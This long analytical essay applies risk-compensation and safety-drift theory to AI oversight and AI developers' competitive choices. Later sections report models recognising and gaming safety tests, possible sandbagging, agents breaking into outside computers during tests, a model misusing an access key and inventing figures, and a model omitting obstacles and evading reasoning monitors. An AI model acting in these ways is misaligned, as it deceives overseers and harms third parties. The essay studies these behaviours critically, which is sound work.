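Alaska Airlines measured jackscrew wear less often, apparently because mechanics had recorded few problems. People who supervise an AI system have a similar reason to check it less as it improves. They find fewer errors, so each hour of checking seems to achieve less. If they also stop doing the work themselves, they may lose some of the skill they need to recognise an error.

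Suppose an AI system makes 10 errors per 1,000 tasks and the people who check its work catch 80% of them, so two get through. A better version makes four errors per 1,000 tasks, but the checkers now catch only half, so two still get through. If the company then gives the new version twice as many tasks and the checkers still catch half the errors, four get through.

| Situation | Tasks | Errors | Share caught | Errors that get through |
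|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| New version, same share caught | 1,000 | 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| New version, smaller share caught | 1,000 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| The same, with twice the tasks | 2,000 | 8 | 50% | 4 |

The engineers expected 60% fewer uncaught errors. But people catch a smaller share of the errors, so the number uncaught per task stays the same, and doing twice as many tasks doubles the total. The company may still be better off if the errors do little damage, because it also gets twice as much work done.

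The share of errors caught can fall even if people check as carefully as before. Suppose eight of the original ten errors were obvious and two were subtle, and the checkers caught only the obvious ones. If the new version makes six fewer obvious errors, two obvious and two subtle ones remain. The checkers still catch every obvious error, but the share caught falls from 80% to 50%. To show that people have become less careful, researchers would have to measure the checking itself or give people errors of the same difficulty before and after the system improves.

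### When is it sensible to check less?

Somebody who checks every task finds one error per 125 checks with the old version and one per 312 or so with the new version, if they catch the same share of errors. If a check takes six minutes, the time spent per error found rises from 12.5 hours to about 31. A company that needs 20 hours to repair an uncaught error should therefore check everything before the improvement, but only the tasks most likely to contain errors afterwards. If an error could kill a patient, spending 31 hours to prevent one would still be well worth it.

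This reasoning can go wrong in the same ways as the ferry company's. The person who saves time by checking less may not be the one harmed by a missed error, and may also be wrong about how reliable the system is. Checking is one of the main ways to find out. Someone who checks all 1,000 tasks finds about three errors with the new version and would find about eight if it became as unreliable as the old one. Someone who checks only 100 would probably find one error or none in either case, so they could easily miss the change.

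### Complacency without a wish for more risk

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of automation complacency have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. A sensible reduction in checking is therefore not complacency. It is hard to decide how much checking would have been right, which depends on the effort checking takes and the harm errors cause.

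Complacency and risk compensation can occur separately. A reviewer who sensibly drops some checks after a system improves is compensating, because this uses up part of the benefit, but is not being complacent. A driver whose attention wanders after two hours may be complacent even though the car has no added safety margin to use up. The two overlap when someone checks too little because the system has improved.

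The motives can also differ. The ferry company accepted more risk because doing so earned it money, whereas somebody who watches a reliable machine all day may take more risk without wanting to or realising it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes two reasons for this. People get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, and operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of a failure. Accurate information about failures could correct that underestimate but would not keep a tired person alert.

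Laboratory research supports the idea that people monitor automation less well when it is more reliable. In one experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Less reliable automation also produces more failures to detect, so it isn't necessarily safer.

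### Drivers who stop watching the road

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) warned that some drivers may develop a false sense of security over time.

Drivers followed for a month in a later study were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something else with their eyes and hands when they used Volvo's Pilot Assist than when they drove unassisted. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that some did this while complying with the system's attention reminders, having learned that an occasional nudge of the steering wheel was enough. These drivers gained something from looking away, so their behaviour could be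 compensation, complacency or both.

The effect on crashes is less clear. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. Partial automation brought no further reduction. Similarly, partial automation in BMWs added no statistically significant benefit beyond that of the other safety features.

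Police records at first seemed more favourable. Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at the institute, found that Rogues with partial automation ran into the vehicle ahead 62% less often than Rogues without any crash-avoidance features. The reduction was 54% for those with the warnings, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead but does not steer. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it. Cars with the system were also more likely to have good headlights, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark.

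Total harm therefore did not clearly rise or fall. Inattention may have cancelled a real benefit, or partial automation may have prevented few crashes in the first place. Neither the insurers nor the police recorded whether the system was on at the time of the crash, so the data can't be used to tell which explanation is right. The vehicles dated from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may work better.

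### Doctors who get used to a second pair of eyes

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how doctors who had got used to this help performed without it.

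Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. In the three months before, the 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days when the AI was off, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

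The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have detected fewer adenomas partly because they were more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose their skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they were used to the AI marking things.

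The study did not measure whether patients were harmed more. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. Harm from missing other adenomas might take years to appear. Worse results on days without AI also don't mean that patients as a group were worse off, since other patients were examined with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. But if doctors in those trials also alternated between working with and without AI, part of that gain could have come from doing worse without it.

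The study is also only an indirect test of how well people check AI. It measured doctors' work when the AI was off, whereas a supervisor has to notice what the AI misses while it is on. Both tasks require people to search actively, so a habit of waiting for the AI to mark something could make them worse at both.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

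| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than before. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

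The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. A temporary effect would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But the Norwegian trial could have missed a moderate decline. For experienced doctors, its result is compatible with odds of detection from 24% lower to 12% higher. It also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which a less careful doctor might be especially likely to miss.

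Evidence of lost skill elsewhere in medicine is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence only in the Polish study. Learning with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality, though it covered only six doctors.

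### What experienced users of coding agents do

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs computer programs with little step-by-step direction. The AI company Anthropic sells one called Claude Code. In early 2026, it required the user's approval for each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. They could also interrupt it while it worked.

Experienced users of AI agents turned on automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in more than 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced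 users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching its work and stepping in when necessary.

The rise in interruptions makes it less likely that these users had simply stopped paying attention. But an interruption doesn't necessarily prevent harm. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. And people who complete 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more than others from the start.

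Checking was also less common on harder work. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on the most complex. Someone trying to check where errors were most likely would probably check complex tasks more, but these can have so many steps that approving each one becomes impractical.

When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is consistent with people sensibly intervening less as the agent improved, though a successful task can still leave a fault that nobody has noticed. Anthropic did not measure whether total harm rose or fell.

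Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that directly tested whether people notice a dangerous action. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding exercise, and at some point in each session the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

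The decline happened within a single session, and the agent did not become more reliable during it. The decline therefore supports the idea that people become less vigilant when they answer the same kind of question repeatedly, but it does not show how they respond to a more reliable AI system. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked through them fastest.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, since they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check. Still, real users approve 97% of such requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do use judgement when the decision seems to matter.

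### More code, but people review a smaller share of it

In most software companies, a developer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before the company merges it into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer using AI. The study ran from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI.

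| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of unreviewed changes grew much faster than their share, because the company's total output of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If the shares in the table apply to the same period, then for every 100 pull requests at the start there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Reviewers also commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39.

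Trust in AI does not seem to be the main reason people check less. He and colleagues found that humans were about as likely to review pull requests labelled as AI work as other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, and wrote about 9% more comments on them. But the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. Reviewers may have wanted to read everything and run out of time, which resembles Rasmussen's workload pressure more than complacency.

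He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, which developers often do when they discover a fault, stayed flat or fell slightly. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat too, though the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. Even a stable merge rate would be weak evidence of stable quality, because a company that reviews less strictly can merge more bad code.

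The total number of reversals can also rise while the rate stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reversals, even though a smaller share of changes was reversed. It is unclear whether total harm rose, because a count of reversals leaves out faults that nobody has found, and the study did not count defects or incidents. Any additional faults also have to be weighed against the extra features the developers delivered and the extra bugs they fixed.

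*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review in code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, but this was also true of pull requests without detectable AI involvement. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of the AI pull requests than of the others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for how much each contributor submitted, which suggests that it came more from the habits of a few prolific people than from a general tendency to check AI code less.

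Studies of open-source software disagree about whether code written with AI gets less attention. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than those written by humans, although they were merged faster. These findings are compatible if a minority of pull requests attract long discussions while most attract none. Comment counts are also a poor guide to human attention, since automated reviewers wrote about half of the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

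## Do AI developers spend safety gains on capability and speed?

An AI developer can use up a safety gain before any customer starts checking the system less carefully. Suppose its researchers find a way to halve the number of unauthorised actions its models take. The company could sell the same model with half as many of these actions. It could instead train a more capable model, release it a month sooner, or let it work longer without supervision.

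### Rasmussen's boundaries at an AI company

An AI developer crosses the boundary of acceptable performance when it can no longer prevent its models from doing serious harm, whether they act on their own or a criminal uses them. It reaches economic failure if it runs out of money or falls so far behind its rivals that customers and investors leave. The workload boundary depends on how much testing and review its staff can do.

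Competition pushes developers to move quickly. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that races between developers are one reason companies may deploy systems before testing them adequately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A company with a three-month lead that spends six extra weeks on testing gives up half of that lead. Staff also look for ways to save effort, such as reusing last year's safety test instead of building a new one.

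*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that organisations often see safety work as a source of cost and delay. One of its examples is Boeing, which suppressed many safety activities for a new subsystem on the 737 MAX under business pressure. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had worked well on a military aircraft, but the MAX version had important differences that pilots did not know about. An AI company could make a similar mistake by relying on a model's good record in one setting when customers give it wider permissions in another. Like Rasmussen, though, Kroll and colleagues draw mainly on disasters, so their cases can't show how often companies resist the pressure.

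Laws, outside assessors, worried customers and recruitment can all counter the pressure for speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He asks new recruits who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name the practice to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to have this influence, which encourages other companies to race too.

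### A boundary that moves when the product improves

Alaska Airlines greased its jackscrews less and less often while the jackscrews stayed the same, but an AI company's product changes with every new model. A closed test environment that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, even if nobody has removed a check or weakened a rule. In that case, the safety boundary has moved closer to the company's working methods, so a rise in accidents need not mean that the company has relaxed them.

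However, the company chose to build the more capable model. In the ferry company model, suppose better safeguards move the boundary out by one unit and a more capable AI moves it back by one. The probability of an accident is then the same as before, whatever the company's reason for training the new AI. If it did so only because it had the safeguards, it has used up the whole safety gain. If it would have done so anyway, it has used up none of the gain, and the safeguards have prevented an increase in accidents.

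An AI company may also misjudge where the safety boundary lies. It relies largely on tests of how its models behave, and these tests are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### What happens when a model recognises the test?

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that reduced covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information. In tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for another. But OpenAI warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which could distort the results. If so, the true improvement may have been smaller, and a company that relied on the tests would overestimate its safety margin.

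OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company checks whether its models behave as intended. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of models recognises tests more easily. The signs include inconsistent responses from software tools, artificial data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain reaction. A test that was realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next, so the company can lose track of the safety boundary just as it moves.

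An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. Infobae reports that the test measured whether models respected warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they more often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested. They did so in 57 to 84% of the test cases and 5 to 24% of the real ones.

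Models succeeded 46% of the time overall, but the result depended on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. Hsu and Arnesen also tried telling models about the test. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it substantially.

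These tests therefore made the models look less safe than they were in use, which could lead a company to be too cautious. But the error could shrink or reverse. If a later model always guessed the purpose correctly, its score might rise from 46% to 61% even if it behaved no better in real use. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are too few to show how large the error usually is.

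Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports a similar concern from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic thinks its models may recognise when they are being tested more consistently than its researchers can detect. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the company might then release it with too little protection.

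In the ferry company model, errors in estimating the boundary raise the average accident rate even when the estimates are right on average. Placing the boundary half a unit too far out raises accidents from 50 to 136 per 100,000 sailings, while placing it half a unit too close lowers them to 18. A company that makes each error half the time averages 77, about 50% more than a company that knows where the boundary is.

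### How a weak safety standard can backfire

Often one company develops a general-purpose AI model and another, more specialized company adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum safety standard for one or both companies.

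The regulator moves first and announces the standard. The developer and the specialist then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how much to invest in the model's safety, and the specialist decides how much more to add. If either walks away, neither earns anything. The full analysis also includes the product's performance, but Laufer and colleagues first derive the backfiring effect with safety alone.

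The following numbers are invented to fit that simpler version. Let D be the developer's safety work and S the specialist's, so that the product's final safety is D + S. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms split the revenue equally. Each firm's safety work becomes more expensive the more it does:

developer's profit = 2 × (D + S) − D²

specialist's profit = 2 × (D + S) − S²

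Without regulation, each firm adds safety until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at one unit each. The final safety is 2, and both firms earn 3.

Now suppose the regulator requires specialists to sell products with a safety of at least 1.8, a standard the product already meets. The developer can then stop doing safety work, because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist still earns a small profit of 0.36, so it stays in the market. The developer's revenue falls slightly, but it no longer pays for safety work, so its profit rises from 3 to 3.6. The final safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

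| Minimum standard | Developer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the specialist only | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.4 for the specialist only | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 for the developer only | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 for the developer, 2.4 for the specialist | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In this example, a standard for the specialist backfires between 1.5 and 2. Below 1.5, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so it doesn't change its behavior. Above 2, the standard makes the product safer than before, but the developer leaves most of the work to the specialist, whose profit shrinks to zero.

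Setting safety standards for both firms can make the product safer and leave both firms better off. Without regulation, each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the extra revenue, so both do too little. The two standards commit each firm to doing more on the understanding that the other will too, which Laufer and colleagues call a commitment device.

The example fixes the revenue split at one half, but in the original model the firms bargain over it. Laufer and colleagues still find that weak standards backfire in a wide range of settings, as long as the developer would have done some safety work without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit. In their own example, with three specialists, a standard that applied only to the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

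The developer in this model does less about safety because it can count on somebody else, as the officers of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* counted on the man responsible for the doors. It has no target level of risk and does not drift toward a boundary. The argument shows that doing less can be profitable, but not that any AI developer has done so. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that customers pay for it. If AI models behave differently in tests, a product could meet the standard when tested but fall short of it in use.

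### Agents that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, four companies disclosed that AI systems had broken into outside organisations' computers during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases.

| Company | Disclosed | Outcome | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | A break-in at Hugging Face, an AI start-up | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
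| Anthropic | 30 July | Break-ins at three organisations | Staff reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | 5 August | A break-in at one company | Meta blamed an error in the set-up of a test run by a contractor |
| Google | 18 September | Break-ins at three companies in May | The *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them |

These cases show that the companies had less margin than they thought, for which there are at least two possible explanations. Under pressure to save time, the companies may have become less strict about isolating their tests, as Rasmussen would expect. Or they may have isolated them as strictly as before while the models became able to escape. Both explanations fit the fact that four companies had similar trouble within a few months, since all of them faced the same competition and were building more capable models. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need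 a record of how each company had isolated its tests over several years.

Anthropic's review also shows how easily a company can miss such events. If each of the three break-ins happened in a single run, the rate was one in 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company that examined 10,000 runs would have about an 80% chance of finding none.

OpenAI also published reports of less serious behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that used someone's access key without permission and then invented the figures it had failed to find. Such reports could serve as a record of near misses, but a rise in their number would be hard to interpret because OpenAI introduced the new reporting system to publish these cases more often.

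### What did the companies give up?

OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face break-in. In August it had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was holding back a larger training run, according to an interview that thezvi quotes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down. In September the company shelved an update called GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised tasks or how well it told users what it had done.

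OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. In November, less than two months after shelving the update, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. On the launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company promises better results on demanding work at lower cost.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report, quotes the finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI judged it to be the company's first publicly released model to reach the "High" level of ability to help improve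 AI, and said it had strengthened its monitoring and security to match.

thezvi argues that a similar score on these tests means OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading and the dangers grow as models improve. This is plausible, but the scores leave out safeguards that surround the model. If cutting off internet access made training much safer, OpenAI may have kept some of the margin even though the model itself was no better behaved. Nobody has published figures that would show which effect was larger.

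Anthropic made a bigger concession in November, when it delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Mathur reports that the company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei could extend the training delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

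These decisions are evidence against the idea that competition always pushes AI companies toward the boundary. The companies gave up time they could have spent on capability, and Amodei described the delays as costly. But under migration theory, an accident can prompt a strong push back from the boundary, as with the jackscrews after flight 261, before the restored margin is gradually lost. A few months is too short to test whether that will happen here. Anthropic's delay is the better counterexample because it was not a response to a new incident, though it did follow months of public concern about the break-ins.

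A company can also deliver less than it promised. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's plan for independent evaluators who would work inside the company with the same access as employees. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. One of them was Transluce, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff would review OpenAI's alignment tests on site. OpenAI gives assessors the access it thinks each evaluation needs. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that this is less access than Altman had promised, though OpenAI still let in more outside scrutiny than before and may extend it after the pilot.

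A company's own rules can also keep its risk steady. Suppose it releases each model as soon as its safeguards bring the estimated risk down to a fixed standard. Better safeguards would then allow it to release more capable models at the same estimated risk. This resembles Wilde's theory, with a written standard in place of a preferred level of risk. The company would have to tighten the standard to make its products safer. Amodei says that Anthropic did so before its next round of training. Anthropic also plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

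### Do unsafe firms lose business?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people and organisations can keep under control without drastic new policies. They argue in part that firms with unsafe products lose business. If so, market pressure counters the drift toward the safety boundary, and a company that uses its whole safety gain to move faster will be worse off.

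The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument. A business that gives an agent access to its files has good reason to avoid one that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have lost little by holding the model back. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares also jumped on news of its delay. One day's share price is weak evidence, though, especially for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier.

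The argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers. Hugging Face and the other organisations suffered break-ins during tests they had not agreed to take part in. A customer who is happy with a model may keep paying for it despite what an unreleased version did to somebody else. In the ferry company model, a company that paid only a tenth of its accident losses chose ten times as many accidents. An AI company whose customers notice only harm to themselves has a similar incentive.

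The market also responds to what customers can see. They can compare speed, price and the quality of the work within days, but few could tell whether a model had become twice as likely to do something catastrophic once in ten million tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for frequent, visible mistakes than for the rare disasters that Rasmussen's theory is meant to explain.

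### Do groups of AI agents show risk homeostasis?

Some researchers apply Wilde's theory to the AI systems themselves. Hiroki Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sexual offenders, has seen patients learn to express remorse without changing their behaviour. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, whose title refers to harm caused by treatment, Fukui (2026) asks whether instructions to behave ethically have a similar effect on language models.

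Fukui ran 1,584 simulations in which several AI agents talked to one another. In the first study, he varied how many agents in a group of ten received ethical instructions, then scored each group on an index of "collective pathology", which covers behaviour such as suppressing dissent. In English, groups with more instructed agents scored much lower, an effect of about 1.8 standard deviations. In Japanese, they scored higher, by about 0.8 standard deviations. Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire" and compares it to risk homeostasis.

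A second study covered 16 languages, and the instructions worked as intended in eight and had either no effect or a harmful one in the rest. In 15 languages they also increased a measure that Fukui calls internal dissociation, the model's counterpart to the gap he had seen between what patients say and what they do. In a third study, he told agents to think as individuals, but this made those agents the main source of the problems. The last study used three language models and found the benefit in English in all three, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model.

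The experiments give a good reason to test safety instructions in more than one language, but they are much weaker evidence for risk homeostasis. Unlike better brakes, the instructions did not protect the agents from anything, and the agents had nothing to gain from taking more risk. A harmful response to an instruction is a side effect, which can be explained without assuming that the agents have a target level of risk.

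Wilde's theory also predicts that risk will return to its former level, but the score fell sharply in English and rose above that level in Japanese. To show homeostasis, Fukui would have to find that groups of agents returned to about the same score after he strengthened their instructions, and that the score changed lastingly only when he altered what the agents stood to gain or lose. The index measures conversation in a simulation, so researchers would also have to show that it predicts harm in real use before they could calculate an offset from it.

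Fukui also misreports Peltzman, who studied the equipment in cars, not seat-belt laws, and claimed a complete offset, not a partial one.

He also suggests, more broadly, that a safety measure can move risk to where nobody measures it. This can happen even if risk homeostasis is wrong, and it also applies to models that recognise tests. If training improves a model's behaviour only in situations that resemble a test, its scores will improve and the remaining risk will be in ordinary use.

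### How could anyone measure the offset?

No study found so far measures how much of a safety gain AI developers offset by adding capability or moving faster. The incidents and pauses show only that companies respond to pressure both to speed up and to slow down.

Suppose a company introduces a better monitor, trains a more capable model and then gives it wider permissions. Researchers could estimate the share of the safety gain used for capability and speed by testing the old and new models with the old and new safeguards.

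| Model | Monitor | Permissions | Unauthorised actions per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Narrow | 10 |
| Old | New | Narrow | 5 |
| New | Old | Narrow | 14 |
| New | New | Narrow | 7 |
| New | New | Wide | 9 |

If the company trained the new model only because it had the better monitor, the monitor should have cut the rate from 10 to 5. The rate fell only to 9, so 80% of the benefit was offset. If the company would have trained the new model anyway, the monitor should have cut the rate from 14 to 7, and the wider permissions, which left it at 9, offset only 29% of the benefit. To tell which case applies, researchers would need the company's plans from before the monitor existed, including what it meant to train, when it meant to release it and how much testing it had scheduled.

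To work out total harm, they would also need the number of tasks. They would have to check the test results against records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did with Codex.

A company could get a more direct answer by repeating the Munich taxi experiment on its own staff. It would randomly assign the new monitor to some teams and leave the others with the old one for a few months. If the teams with the better monitor gave their agents wider permissions or reviewed less of their work, the difference would show how much of the added protection they were using up. The experiment would miss decisions that only senior managers make, such as when to release a model. To study those, researchers would have to compare several companies over several years, using release dates, testing time and incident rates that all of them recorded in the same way.

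## What keeps an added margin in place?

If a company ran such an experiment and found that its teams were using up the margin from a new safeguard, it could respond in at least five ways. The table shows what each response would change for the ferry company in the earlier model, which had 50 accidents per 100,000 sailings and used up any margin that engineers added.

| Approach | What changes for the ferry company | Example with AI |
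|---|---|---|
| Make the boundary visible | It stops misjudging how close it is to an accident | Reviewers practise on planted errors |
| Keep up a counter-gradient | Running its ships harder brings trouble as well as money | Audits and lawsuits |
| Change what people want | Sailing without accidents pays better | Rewards for reporting faults |
| Set a limit | It can't run its ships harder even if it wants to | An account that cannot delete records |
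| Protect recovery | A mistake does less harm | Backups, and staff who can still do the work |

### Showing people where the boundary is

Rasmussen thought that excessive margins were likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure. He preferred to identify the boundary of safe operation, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them learn to cope near it. Letting people work close to a known boundary might then be safer and more productive than requiring a wide margin.

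The ferry model partly supports him. A company that misjudges the boundary equally often in both directions would have about a third fewer accidents if it knew the true position, without running its ships any less hard on average. But a company that always placed the boundary half a unit too close had only 18 accidents per 100,000 sailings. Accurate information would raise that to 50, because the company would discover its unused margin and start using it.

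Real-world evidence is also mixed. American airlines learned from near misses when the danger was obvious, but crashes increased in Israel when green traffic lights blinked to warn drivers that the light was about to change. Drivers had two or three seconds to decide whether to stop and no chance to practise, whereas Rasmussen wanted people to have both information and practice.

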